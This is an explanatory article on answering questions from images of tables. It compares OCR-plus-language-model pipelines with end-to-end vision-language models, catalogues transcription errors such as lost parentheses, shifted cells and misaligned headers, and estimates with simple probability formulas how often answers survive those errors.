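# Reading tables from images: error propagation in OCR-plus-language-model pipelines compared with end-to-end vision-language models

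## Two ways to answer a question from a picture of a table

Table question answering means answering a question in ordinary language from the contents of a table. Most research on it assumes that the table is already text, as in a spreadsheet or the source code of a web page, but many tables exist only as images. An image file stores a colour for each pixel, but not the rows, columns and numbers that a person sees in the picture.

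Software can answer a question from a picture of a table in two ways. A pipeline first turns the image into text, called the transcript, and then gives the transcript to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, including answers to questions. A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text and can answer from the picture without a separate transcript, which is called end-to-end reading. The language model in a pipeline has only the transcript to work from, and a misread digit in a transcript looks exactly like a correct one.

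Take a company with three lines of business whose annual report survives only as a scan. One page shows operating profit by segment:

| Operating profit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 412 | 438 | 451 |
| Storage | 96 | 103 | 118 |
| Repair | (27) | 14 | 31 |
| Total | 481 | 555 | 600 |

In accounting, parentheses mark a loss, so Repair lost 27 in 2023 and earned 14 in 2024. Suppose the question is how much Repair's profit changed from 2023 to 2024. The answer is a rise of 41, since 14 − (−27) = 41. The number 41 isn't on the page, so a system has to find the right row, match two numbers to the right years, and treat the parentheses as a minus sign. If it misses the parentheses, it calculates a fall of 13 instead.

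### Why the picture is often all there is

Some tables are available only as images, most obviously scans and photographs of paper. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Table Retrieval and Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models*, name financial reports, handwritten records and document scans, and point out that a table image is often easier to obtain than a text version. Screenshots pasted into reports also lack the underlying cells.

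PDFs are a less obvious case, because a reader can often select and copy their text. *FinePDFs* (2025), the AI company Hugging Face's account of extracting text from a pool of more than a billion PDFs, describes the format as a set of commands for drawing characters and lines at given positions. A PDF of the annual report may well contain the string 438 and its position on the page, but it need not contain anything that identifies 438 as the Freight figure for 2024.

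PDFs can include tags that record reading order, headings and table headers, but few authors or publishers supply them. Kumar and Wang (2024), in *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs*, ran Adobe's accessibility checker on 19,997 scholarly PDFs from 2014 to 2023. Only 12.6% passed as tagged, and 13.4% passed the check for table headers. The table-header figure is rough because the checker tends to fail untagged files even when they contain no table, and can pass a table that someone has tagged as a paragraph. But about seven in eight files were untagged, so tagged table headers are rare whatever the exact figure.

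Some PDFs have no usable characters, typically because each page is a scan. In a sample that Hugging Face labelled, 144 of 1,388 complete files (about one in ten) needed character recognition, as did 83 of 232 files (more than a third) that the web crawler had cut short because they were large. A pipeline can copy the characters directly from the other files, which removes one source of error, but it still has to rebuild the table. Hugging Face used simple layout rules for this, and many of the resulting tables had misaligned columns or missing headers.

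### The pipeline, step by step

A pipeline starts with table detection, which returns a rectangle around each table on a page. If a rectangle cuts off the line with the years, a later step that works from the cropped picture cannot recover them.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the printed characters in an image into text. Usually, a detector first marks the places where there is writing, and a recogniser then converts each marked strip into characters. For the scanned page, the result is a collection of strings with coordinates. One of them is "(27)", but nothing yet connects it with Repair or 2023.

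Table structure recognition makes that connection by finding the rows, columns, headers and merged cells. Soric, Manolescu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents*, define a table as a list of rows, where each row is a list of cells and some cells may span several rows or columns. Table Transformer, one of the systems they tested, uses two neural networks. The first locates tables on the page. The second takes the cropped table and the positions of the words and marks out the structure, so that each word can go into the cell whose area it falls in. Other systems find the cells first, then recognise the characters in each one.

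The pipeline then converts the grid into a sequence of text that a language model can take as input. Common formats are HTML, which can record that a cell spans two columns, and Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars and has no standard way to record a span. In Markdown the Repair row becomes `| Repair | (27) | 14 | 31 |`. On the page, 14 is below 2024. In the transcript, 14 is the third item in its row and 2024 is the third item in a row some distance earlier, so the two can be matched only by counting items.

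Finally, the language model receives the transcript and the question and writes an answer. If the transcript is correct, this step is ordinary table question answering and doesn't require the picture. But an incorrect transcript may show no sign of error, because a table can lose cells or have its columns misaligned and still be valid HTML (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *MERIT*).

Each step in a pipeline works on the previous step's output, so an early error can cause later ones. This error propagation is easy to miss in published test results. Soric and colleagues object that most benchmarks score detection and structure recognition separately, and test structure recognition on table images that somebody has already cropped correctly. A structure recogniser that does well on such a test can still do badly when a real detector supplies the crops.

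Document parsers have come to use fewer models in recent years. *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) describes the older arrangement, in which specialised models for text, tables and formulas follow layout detection, each needing its own upkeep. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) replaces the specialised models with one small VLM of 0.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but keeps a separate layout model in front. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a single model of 0.8 billion parameters that converts a whole page to Markdown. It scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a public test of document parsing, ahead of the multi-stage systems that had held the top three places.

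In papers on document parsing, "end-to-end" means that one model, such as OvisOCR2, covers everything from page to transcript. Answering a question about Repair's profit still requires giving that transcript to a language model, so for question answering OvisOCR2 is the first half of a pipeline. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) criticizes traditional two-stage OCR systems for an "irreversible loss of visual context". The criticism applies equally to a single model's transcript if the language model receives it without the picture.

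### How a vision-language model answers from the image

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested six openly available VLMs that share one basic design. A visual encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent what each part of the image contains. A language decoder, much like an ordinary language model, takes the visual tokens and the question and writes the answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

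Jiang and colleagues write this as a formula. Let I be the image, q the question, f the visual encoder, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the answer. Then

P(answer | I, q) = P(y₁ | f(I), q) × P(y₂ | y₁, f(I), q) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, f(I), q) × …

The term f(I) appears in every factor, so the encoded picture remains available for each token the model writes. The formula for a pipeline replaces each f(I) with the transcript s = T(I), where T covers every step from table detection to the finished line of text.

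Suppose two scans differ only in that one has (27) and the other has 27, and that T produces "27" for both. The language model then gets identical input and cannot tell the scans apart, however capable it is. A better language model can sometimes guess that a transcript is faulty, for instance when a total does not add up, but it cannot check the image.

The other consequence is that T runs without q. The transcriber has to get every cell right because it doesn't have the information that the question will be about Repair, whereas a VLM has the question in its input while it processes the image. On the other hand, one transcript can serve many questions, while a VLM normally has to process the image again for each one (though systems can store part of that work).

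End-to-end reading still loses information, because the encoding f(I) is a compressed version of the picture. A VLM can misread small print or take a number from the wrong row. It also leaves less to inspect than an OCR pipeline, which produces a transcript that anyone can compare with the scan. Hormazábal Lagos, Bueno Sáez and colleagues (2025) complain in *ExpliCIT-QA* that VLMs do not reliably reveal which cells an answer came from.

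### Two-pass reading

A pipeline can use a VLM instead of conventional OCR. In two-pass reading, the VLM transcribes the image, and then the same VLM or a separate language model answers from the transcript alone. Sun and colleagues used this method as a diagnostic tool. They first gave the model an image and asked only for the text in it, then gave the model its own text back, without the image, and asked for the solution. A wrong answer can come from either the reading or the reasoning, and checking the saved text helps to tell which.

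They also ran a one-pass version, in which the model had to copy out the text and then solve the task in a single response. Both versions produce a transcript, but in the one-pass version the model still has the image as input when it writes its answer. So the one-pass version has more in common with end-to-end reading, and two-pass reading is a pipeline even when the same VLM does both steps.

Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues built a system on the same principle with more steps, and they illustrate it with a real financial table. The image shows net sales for North America, International and Consolidated in 2011, 2012 and 2013, with three blocks of percentages stacked under the same year headings. The question is what North American net sales were in 2013. A VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, first plans how to flatten the layout, then writes a plain table with one row for each year and region. From this table,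 a language model, Qwen 3, lists the steps in words: keep the rows for North America, keep 2013, and take the value under net sales. It then turns the steps into a short Python program, which runs on the transcribed table and returns 44517, matching the printed figure of $44,517.

The arithmetic in such a system is as reliable as Python's. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and up to three attempts. But a misread number doesn't crash the program, so the error goes uncaught.

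The transcript in this example has six rows, one for each of two regions in each of three years. It omits the Consolidated lines, which the question did not need. Finding consolidated sales for 2013 from the transcript would require adding 44,517 and 29,935, whereas the image shows the total, 74,452. Simplifying a complicated table requires choosing what to keep, and in two-pass reading a VLM does this before the answering stage begins.

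### Where the case for dropping OCR came from

The idea of leaving out the transcript is older than today's large VLMs. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) presented an early landmark, the Donut model, in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, which was published at a computer vision conference in 2022. They objected to OCR as a first stage because it takes a lot of computation, adapts poorly to new languages and document types, and makes errors that propagate to later stages. They argued that error propagation was worse for scripts with many complex characters, such as Chinese and Korean. Developers usually dealt with it by adding another module to correct the OCR output, which made the system bigger and more expensive to maintain.

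Donut had an encoder for the image and a decoder for the text. It was trained to predict the text of document images word by word, using 11 million scanned English pages and 2 million synthetic ones. A commercial OCR service supplied the target text for the scanned pages, so Donut's training depended partly on OCR even though the trained model ran without it.

DocVQA is a test with 50,000 questions about more than 12,000 documents, and its score gives partial credit for near misses in spelling. Donut scored 67.5, while LayoutLMv2, a model that takes OCR text and its positions along with the image, scored 78.1 but took about twice as long per page. A larger version of LayoutLMv2, with extra training data, scored 86.7 on the full test but only 67.3 on handwritten documents, where Donut scored 72.1. This is consistent with OCR errors lowering the score, because OCR is weakest on handwriting.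 Kim and colleagues also tried four OCR engines on a set of receipts and found that the accuracy of the OCR-based models depended heavily on the choice of engine. Both findings support their case only indirectly, because neither shows how many wrong answers a perfect transcript would have corrected.

In *Pix2Struct*, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022; published 2023) built the same kind of model in a different way. They trained it on 80 million screenshots of web pages, with parts of the text masked, to produce a simplified version of the HTML behind each one. This teaches the model layout as well as characters. They objected to external OCR because it adds engineering complexity, limits adaptability and can increase the computation required. They said little about errors beyond noting that OCR output can be noisy, although people sometimes cite the paper for the error propagation argument.

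On DocVQA, Pix2Struct scored 76.6, which was better than Donut but below the best OCR-based system, at 84.7. Even a model that used only the text and its position on the page, not the image, scored 81. On questions about charts, the best earlier system first predicted the data table behind the chart, then used it to answer, and got 45.5% right, while Pix2Struct answered from the chart itself and got 58.6%. One plausible explanation is that skipping the intermediate text helps most where that text is hard to get right, and printed documents were already fairly easy for OCR. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that OCR pipelines could be appropriate or even necessary in some domains.

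Those scores are weak evidence about present-day models, because Donut and Pix2Struct had at most 1.3 billion parameters and needed separate training for each task. Researchers still make the same argument, though. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) gives error propagation as the reason research has moved towards models that work directly on document images, and Xu and colleagues repeat Donut's complaints almost item by item, citing it. Meanwhile, OCR itself has changed greatly. When PaddleOCR-VL or OvisOCR2 writes the transcript, a VLM reads the image in both designs, so old findings about conventional OCR engines no longer settle which design makes fewer mistakes.

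## What goes wrong when a table is turned into text

In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 57 ways to transcribe a table wrongly. They rate 27 as critical because they can mislead a reader, 18 as major because they lose or misplace content but leave a visible gap, and 9 as minor. They leave the other three ungraded because the harm depends on the use. The ratings are their own judgement, and their employer, LlamaIndex, sells a document parser.

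For question answering, the damage also depends on the question. An error in the Storage row of the annual report's profit table does not affect the answer to a question about Repair.

### Finding the table

Errors can start before character recognition. In *Zero-Shot Table Extraction in Business Documents*, Thomas, Coustaty and colleagues separate out the tables that a system misses, merges or splits. A missed table is often the least dangerous, because the language model has no figures to work from and can reply that it found none.

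A split table is riskier because usually only the first part keeps the header. If the profit table splits below the Storage row, the second part has the Repair and Total rows but no years above them, and the model has to infer that the columns are the same as before.

The detector can also merge two tables into one. Suppose the report prints a table of staff numbers directly under the profit table, and the detector draws one rectangle around both. The second table's header becomes an ordinary row, and the transcript now has two rows labelled Freight. A question about Freight in 2024 then has two candidate answers, a profit and a number of employees.

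The rectangle can also be slightly too small, which may cut off the bottom row, often the total. If it is slightly too large, it takes in a caption, a footnote or part of the next paragraph, and that text then turns up inside cells. *DOCR-Inspector* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking the output of document parsers, treats this as a separate error type.

### Wrong characters, signs and units

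OCR software often confuses characters that look alike, such as 0 and O or 1 and l. In a column of numbers, a letter is fairly easy to spot. "4l2", with the letter l in the middle, isn't a number, and a language model will probably read it as 412. Misreading one digit as another is worse, because the result is still a valid number.

In *FinCriticalED*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested OCR systems and VLMs on 859 pages of financial documents, in which trained annotators had marked 9,481 important facts. In a table describing an issue of securities, GPT-4o transcribed $21,429,000 as $21,829,000.

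A wrong digit leads to a wrong answer when a question asks for that cell or for a sum or difference that includes it, but it often leaves rankings unchanged. For example, if Freight's 438 is misread as 488, Freight is still the largest segment.

OCR loses signs more easily because they are so small. If it misses the parentheses around Repair's loss in 2023, the row becomes `| Repair | 27 | 14 | 31 |`. The rise of 41 becomes a fall of 13 (14 − 27 = −13), and a question about whether any segment made a loss also gets the wrong answer. Yet 84 of the table's 86 printed characters, excluding spaces, are still correct.

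Doulcet and colleagues rate missing parentheses as a minor error in running text, where parentheses usually enclose an aside or a telephone area code, but as a critical error in a table of accounts. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the same point with a bank statement that shows a payroll payment as (480,000.00). Without the parentheses, the payment would be read as money received.

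Misread decimal points and thousands separators cause errors of scale. Lonkar gives the example of 1,250.00 read as 12,500.00. Another is 48,215 transcribed as 48.215, which a German reader would take as the same amount but an American reader would take as a thousandth of it. Software written to catch such errors can miss them. An early version of the ParseBench-2 scoring program treated a change from 35 to 3.5 as a rewording and penalized it enough in only 56% of the 45 tables tested, which rose to 98% after a revision.

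Units often appear outside the grid, in a title or a line above the table, where they are easy to lose. In the test by He and colleagues, MinerU2.5, an open document parser, got 98.76% of the marked numbers right but only 54.05% of the monetary units, a category that includes currency symbols and words such as "million". Its overall word overlap with the correct text was 95.71%, so the unit errors would be easy to miss from that score alone.

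If the line "£ million" disappears from above the profit table, a model can still calculate that Repair's profit rose by 41. But it can't tell whether that means £41 million or £41,000, so it will make mistakes when comparing the figure with one from a table in thousands.

### Cells and rows in the wrong place

Structure errors can leave every character correct and still change what the table means. A cell's column in the transcript depends on its position in the row, so if the parser leaves one cell out, everything after it moves left. Here it has skipped Repair's loss in 2023:

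| Operating profit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 412 | 438 | 451 |
| Storage | 96 | 103 | 118 |
| Repair | 14 | 31 | |
| Total | 481 | 555 | 600 |

Repair now seems to have earned 14 in 2023 and 31 in 2024, a rise of 17. The blank at the end looks like a figure that the company hasn't published yet. In the raw output the row may be one cell short, which a program can detect by counting cells. But software that displays or converts tables often fills short rows with blanks, and then counting no longer reveals the error. Doulcet and colleagues describe the more common form of this error, in which a parser skips a cell that was empty on the page.

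A value can also move to the neighbouring column without leaving a gap. Lonkar notes that on a bank statement, a number that moves from the debit to the credit column turns a payment into a receipt, even though the number itself is right.

Parsers can lose whole rows as well. Without Storage, the table looks like this:

| Operating profit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 412 | 438 | 451 |
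| Repair | (27) | 14 | 31 |
| Total | 481 | 555 | 600 |

If the Storage row is missing from the transcript, a model asked how much Storage earned in 2024 can detect that there is no such row and may report this. If it is asked how many segments the company has, the transcript supports a confident answer of two, although the page shows three. The omission also makes Repair appear to be the second most profitable segment. In general, a missing row causes visible failures in lookups but silent errors in counts, averages and rankings.

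Extra rows do similar harm. A parser may raise the row count by repeating a row or by treating the second line of a long label as a separate row with no values. VLMs can also invent a row with a believable label such as "Other", which is related to their tendency to replace unusual text with something more plausible.

Sometimes a parser loses only part of an entry. In an example from the benchmark study *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), the parser Logics-Parsing-v2 transcribed a table of environmental, social and governance scores. It kept all three scores but left out the label "Social" and that category's 25% weight. The weighted average can't be calculated from that transcript, but a language model might still attempt the calculation.

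Some structural changes affect question answering less than their severity ratings suggest. Doulcet and colleagues count two swapped columns as a major error even when each header moves with its column. Such a swap affects a question about "the last column" but not one about 2024.

### Headers and merged cells

A header error affects every figure beneath it. If the header row shifts one column to the right, the label 2023 ends up over the 2024 figures and 2024 over the 2025 figures. Repair's rise again comes out as 17, and Freight's comes out as 13 instead of 26. One wrong year in the header mislabels a single column.

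He et al. found this kind of misalignment in output from Llama models. On a share ownership form, the entry for direct or indirect ownership appeared under the next column's header, "Nature of Indirect Beneficial Ownership".

Tables with two levels of headers are especially vulnerable. Take another table from the same report:

| | Revenue | | Operating profit | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
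| Repair | 210 | 236 | 14 | 31 |

On the page, "Revenue" and "Operating profit" are merged cells that each cover two columns. HTML records this with the colspan attribute. If the parser omits it, each header takes up only one column, and "Operating profit" shifts left, above the 2025 revenue column. A model that follows the headers literally then gives Repair's 2025 operating profit as 236 instead of 31.

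If the parser drops the upper header row, the columns are labeled only 2024, 2025, 2024, 2025, and nothing distinguishes revenue from profit. Labels that cover several rows, such as a region beside a group of countries, can be lost in the same way.

A parser can flatten the two header levels without losing anything by joining them into "Revenue 2024", "Revenue 2025" and so on. Doulcet and colleagues rate this as a major error, which seems too harsh for question answering, because every column still has its full label. Markdown, however, usually puts the text of a merged header over the first column and leaves the next one blank, as above, so the model has to work out how far each header extends.

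### Footnotes, shading and crossed-out text

A parser can misread a footnote mark as part of the number it is attached to. If the report prints Repair's 2025 profit as 31 with a small raised 2, the parser may write 312, which makes Repair appear to have earned more than Storage. The transcript may also omit the note itself if it sits below the table. If that note explains that the 31 includes a one-off insurance payment, the language model can't properly answer a question about Repair's underlying growth without it.

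Colour and shading are usually lost even when the parser reads everything correctly. If a report shades its unaudited figures, for example, a Markdown transcript won't show which figures are unaudited, because Markdown has no standard way to record a cell's background. HTML can record it with style attributes, but ParseBench-2 treats those as harmless extra markup in tables, so preserving them doesn't improve a parser's score on that benchmark.

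Crossed-out text is more dangerous, because an old fee without its line looks like the current one. Doulcet and colleagues rate that as critical.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OCR-Reasoning Benchmark*, offer some indirect evidence about what text leaves out. They asked language models questions about receipts, charts, handwritten notes and other material, giving them OCR text instead of the images. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 41.2% of the numerical analysis questions correctly but only 17.4% of the spatial relationship questions. The spatial questions may have been harder, however, and the test wasn't specific to tables.

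### Silent errors and garbled output

A silent error is a wrong reading that leaves a well-formed, plausible table with no sign of failure. The corrupted profit tables above all contain silent errors once a blank cell is added to the short row. Each then has a header and the right number of cells in every row, and would display normally.

Zhang and colleagues have a category for garbled output, which covers tables that won't display or have a chaotic layout, for example because HTML tags are missing or the parser has nested tables inside one another. A simple program can catch much of this by checking that the tags match, that the rows are equally long and that number columns contain numbers, but these checks would miss a wrong value such as the Repair profit of 27. When a check fails, the pipeline can try again or send the page to a person.

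Errors elsewhere on a page are a poor guide to whether its important figures are right. In a small sample of pages that financial experts reviewed for He and colleagues, DeepSeek-OCR made errors outside the marked facts on 86.3% of pages but got a marked fact wrong on only 17.6%. MinerU2.5 got a marked fact wrong on 23.5% of pages. On 8.8% of pages, its only errors were in marked facts, so nothing else on the page would have raised suspicion.

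Current systems still make serious errors on pages they mostly transcribe well. ParseBench-2 scores each page by how much content the parser recovered, but caps that score based on the number and severity of the errors. On the main set of table pages, the cap determined the score for 17% of pages with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest share among 35 commercial configurations, and for 55% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 terra on a low reasoning setting, the highest. Minor and visible errors also lower the cap, so these percentages aren't rates of silent errors, but they show how often a score based only on recovered content would overstate a transcript's quality.

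A language model often can't detect a silent error because the wrong table is as believable as the right one. A repair business could easily earn 27 one year and 14 the next. Some clues remain, such as the 2023 column now adding up to 535 when the printed total is 481. But answering a question about Repair doesn't require adding up the column, so a model may never do it.

Converting a table to ordinary Markdown also discards the confidence score that an OCR engine can report for each word and the location of each figure on the page. Lonkar argues that every extracted figure should keep both.

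VLMs have had difficulty finding transcription errors even when they can see the original image. Zhang and colleagues showed VLMs 242 table images with their transcripts, 196 of which contained errors, and asked which of six error types were present. The best general-purpose model had an F1 score of about 34%, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A small model trained for the task scored 62%. Newer models may well do better, but the language model in a pipeline normally isn't told to look for errors and can't compare the transcript with the image.

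### What the surrounding text can repair

Some errors do little harm because the correct reading is easy to infer. DeepSeek-OCR and MinerU2.5 repeatedly misread the legal term "transferor", for example as "transfessor". A language model given the rest of the contract can probably recover the word. Likewise, if the profit table's headers read 2023, 2O24 and 2025, with a letter O in the second, the sequence leaves little doubt that the second year is 2024.

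Repetition elsewhere on the page can also help a language model detect errors. In one case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, the parser GLM-OCR changed the total on a shipping document from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00 but correctly transcribed the same amount where it was written out in words. A model that compares the two can tell that something is wrong, and might reasonably trust the words.

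If 14 is misread as 74 in a table without totals, and the number appears nowhere else, the correct value cannot be recovered from the transcript. A misread name can be just as hard to recover if the result is another plausible name. For example, "Riverside" misread as "Riverview" looks like a different place rather than a spelling mistake.

Whether an OCR error gets corrected also depends on how the pipeline uses the transcript. A language model will usually connect "Repalr" with "Repair". A program that searches for the exact word, as in systems that answer by writing Python, will find nothing, though this failure is at least visible.

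Repairs can also introduce errors. If a company reported figures for 2021, 2023 and 2024, a model may wrongly change the first year to 2022 to make the years consecutive. Lonkar therefore wants systems to store the text exactly as printed, separately from any interpretation of it, so that a reviewer can see what changed.

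## Calculating the chance that an answer survives transcription

A question's evidence cells are the cells and headers that a system must read correctly to answer it. The more evidence cells a question has, the more likely the system is to misread at least one. A short calculation gives a first estimate of how fast this risk grows.

### From characters to cells

OCR tests usually report a character error rate. This is the smallest number of single-character changes (insertions, deletions and substitutions) that would turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. If this rate, e, is 0.5%, about one character in 200 is wrong, and any given character has a 99.5% chance of being right.

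Assume for now that every character carries the same risk and that one error doesn't make another more likely. A cell with L characters is right only if every character is, which has probability

(1 − e)^L

For a six-character cell that is 0.995^6, or 97.0%. A question with k evidence cells of this length depends on L × k characters, so the chance that they are all right is

(1 − e)^(Lk)

The change between two years depends on two figures, and both are transcribed correctly 94.2% of the time. The sum of a twelve-cell column depends on 72 characters, and all of them are transcribed correctly only 69.7% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the character error rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one wrong character in 1,400.

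These figures leave out the headers. Looking up one number also depends on reading its row label and year correctly, so three cells matter. If each has six characters and nothing else in the table would reveal a misread header, the chance that the answer survives drops from 97.0% to 91.4%.

### Placement and reasoning

A correctly read number can still end up in the wrong place, and a model can still make a mistake with a perfect transcript. Let s be the probability that a cell lands in the right row and column, and r the probability that the language model answers correctly from a correct transcript. Then

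P(correct answer) = (1 − e)^(Lk) × s^k × r

With s = 99% and r = 95%, both invented for illustration, the formula gives:

| Evidence cells | Characters right | Characters and placement right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 92.3% | 87.7% |
| 12 | 69.7% | 61.8% | 58.7% |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because r is usually lower for a long sum than for a lookup. *TABVERSE* (2026), a test of table questions in several formats, found that models doing lookups often picked a plausible cell from the right column but the wrong row. In sums and counts, they skipped rows or counted them twice, and these errors have more chances to occur in a longer column.

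Hamdi, Tamasna and Paquet (2026), in *DenTab*, measured something close to r by giving models correct HTML transcripts of tables from French dental estimates. The VLM Qwen3-VL-32B answered 97.2% of lookups correctly but only 76.8% of sums. When the model wrote a short program and ordinary software did the arithmetic, its score on sums rose to 95.9%. So a pipeline that adds up columns can raise r considerably with a short program, but this doesn't improve the other two factors.

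The term s^k, by contrast, is often too pessimistic. It assumes that each cell is misplaced independently, but a header that shifts by one column misplaces every figure beneath it. If that happens in one table in 100 and nothing else goes wrong, all twelve cells are in the right place 99% of the time, whereas the formula gives 88.6%.

### When errors cluster

Character errors cluster too. A crisp scan may have none, while a blurred fax has dozens. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.5%, but one table in ten has a rate of 5% and the other nine have no errors at all. In the bad table, the twelve-cell sum survives 0.95^72 of the time, or 2.5%. Averaged over all ten tables, its chance is

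0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 90.2%

That compares with 69.7% when the errors fall evenly. A one-cell lookup hardly changes, at 97.4% instead of 97.0%.

For a given average error rate, differences between tables can only raise the average survival rate, because (1 − e)^(Lk) falls steeply at first and then flattens out as e increases. Once a sum is wrong, further errors in the same column do no further harm, and they leave fewer errors for other tables.

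The 90.2% figure still describes users' experience poorly, because nine tables out of ten cause no problems and the tenth almost never gives a correct sum. Someone building a pipeline for documents like these would gain more from a check that catches bad scans than from a slightly better OCR engine.

Errors also cluster within a page. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, ran their own handwriting recogniser on 373 Greek papyri and compared its output with artificial copies that had the same number of errors scattered through the text. The median character error rate was 22%. In the scattered copies, 37% of four-letter sequences survived, as the formula predicts (0.78^4 = 37%). In the real output, 60% survived, because three quarters of the errors were next to another error, which left longer stretches of text intact. A program that sorted the papyri by document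 type scored 0.82 on the real output and 0.50 on the scattered copies (1 is perfect). Ancient handwriting differs greatly from printed tables, but the comparison isolates the effect of clustering.

Older figures for print show the same pattern. *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (Tanner, Muñoz and Ros, 2009) reports that 83.6% of characters and 78% of words were correct in the OCR text of the British Library's nineteenth-century newspapers. If character errors were independent, only about 41% of five-letter words would be correct (0.836^5).

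Accuracy for numbers was only 64.1%, probably because OCR engines check words against a dictionary, which doesn't help with a number like 438. Tanner and colleagues avoided tables when they chose their samples, so these numbers were mostly in running text. When the formula is applied to a table, clustering makes the result too low, and an error rate measured on ordinary prose makes it too high.

Some published error rates are unsuitable for the formula. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) reports a character error rate of 31% for the OCR engine PaddleOCR on a set of receipts. At that rate, a six-character value would survive 11% of the time, and most addresses practically never. Yet Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, extracted 57.4% of the fields exactly from this text, compared with 68.7% from correct text. The 31% includes differences in line order, and a correct line in the wrong place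 adds many character errors without changing any values. Estimating a usable e requires comparing corresponding cells, preferably numeric ones.

### Which questions are most sensitive

So far, any error in the evidence cells has counted as a wrong answer. That is right for a sum and too strict for many other questions. In 2024, the three segments of the example company earned 438, 103 and 14, and the printed total is 555. The three segment figures have eight digits, and each could be misread as any of nine others, which makes 72 possible single-digit errors. The number of them that change the answer depends heavily on the question:

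| Question about 2024 | Errors that change the answer, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| What do the three segment figures add up to? | 72 |
| How much did Storage earn? | 27 |
| Which segment earned the most? | 6 |
| How many segments earned more than 100? | 3 |
| Did every segment make a profit? | 0 |
| Do the three figures match the printed total? | 72 |

Freight stays the largest segment unless a transcription error changes its 4 to a 0 or Storage's 1 to a 5 or higher. If the runner-up had earned 437, many more errors would change the answer. The margin also matters for counts, where one of the three harmful errors changes Storage's 103 to exactly 100.

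Yes-or-no questions appear at both ends of the table, so the form of an answer is a poor guide to its sensitivity to transcription errors. A random guess on a yes-or-no question also has a 50% chance of being right, which can make a bad transcript look better than it is.

The table covers only misread digits, not lost signs or missing rows.

To allow for harmless errors, let S be the chance that all the evidence is right and in place, and h the chance of a correct answer when it isn't. Then

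P(correct answer) = S × r + (1 − S) × h

At a character error rate of 0.5%, all eight digits are transcribed correctly 96.1% of the time. For the sum, h is close to zero, so transcription errors make about 3.9% of answers wrong. For the largest segment, h is about 11/12 if all misreadings are equally likely, so they make only 0.3% of answers wrong.

DenTab provides a rough test of this on real images, and its results fit the pattern. Replacing the image with correct HTML raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 61.9% to 68.2% on finding the largest value and from 93.6% to 94.4% on counts. On sums, with software doing the arithmetic in both cases, the score was 95.9% with the correct transcript and 82.9% with the model's own.

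Lookups don't fit this pattern. Their accuracy rose from 82.9% to 97.2%, a slightly larger gain than for sums. This may be because the median table in DenTab has only five rows, so a typical sum involves few cells, while a lookup has to match a key in one column and return the exact contents of another. A long treatment description can contain more characters than a short column of prices.

If a table prints the total, a question about a sum can also require only a lookup. On questions that asked for a figure from a total row, the same model scored 93.3% from the image and 94.5% from correct HTML.

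Language models raise h further by answering correctly despite errors in the text. In *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), a study of how OCR errors affect systems that search documents before answering, about half of Qwen2-7B's correct answers on badly corrupted data came from text with errors in it. The larger Qwen2-72B did this more often, by 9.4 percentage points for formatting errors and 3.5 for content errors.

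Even when a model knows which values are wrong, though, it can't always recover the correct ones. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared tables whose errors had been marked but not corrected with tables whose errors had been repaired. Three language models that could run code scored 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables. The study covered data errors in general, not just OCR errors.

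A language model sometimes hides an OCR error by trying to repair it. On one of Anvari's receipts, PaddleOCR read the date 7/6/2016 as "7/0z018", which is obviously broken. Qwen2.5-7B returned 7/02/2018, which is a valid date but the wrong one.

### Passing on only the best guess

Many OCR engines calculate probabilities for several readings of a doubtful character, but an ordinary transcript keeps only the most likely one. If an engine gives a smudged digit a 0.6 chance of being a 3 and a 0.4 chance of being an 8, the transcript shows only the 3.

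If the digit belongs to a year header, this may not matter. Say the headers come out as 2017, 2013 and 2019. The neighbours point to 2018 even without the alternative, which only makes the correction more certain. If the neighbours favour 2018 by 99 to 1, combining that with the engine's probabilities gives

(0.4 × 0.99) / (0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 98.5%

The same digit could instead appear in an isolated figure, such as a repair bill of either £43 or £48, with no total or second mention to check it against. If the engine's probabilities are accurate, £43 is right 60% of the time. Giving the language model both readings can't improve on that, because if it has to name one figure, it should still choose £43.

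The transcript omits the uncertainty in the reading. A model that had both readings could report both, ask for a better scan, or decline to answer. With only "43" in the transcript, it has no grounds for doing any of these, even when declining would be better. For example, if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −2, answering has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, compared with 0 for declining.

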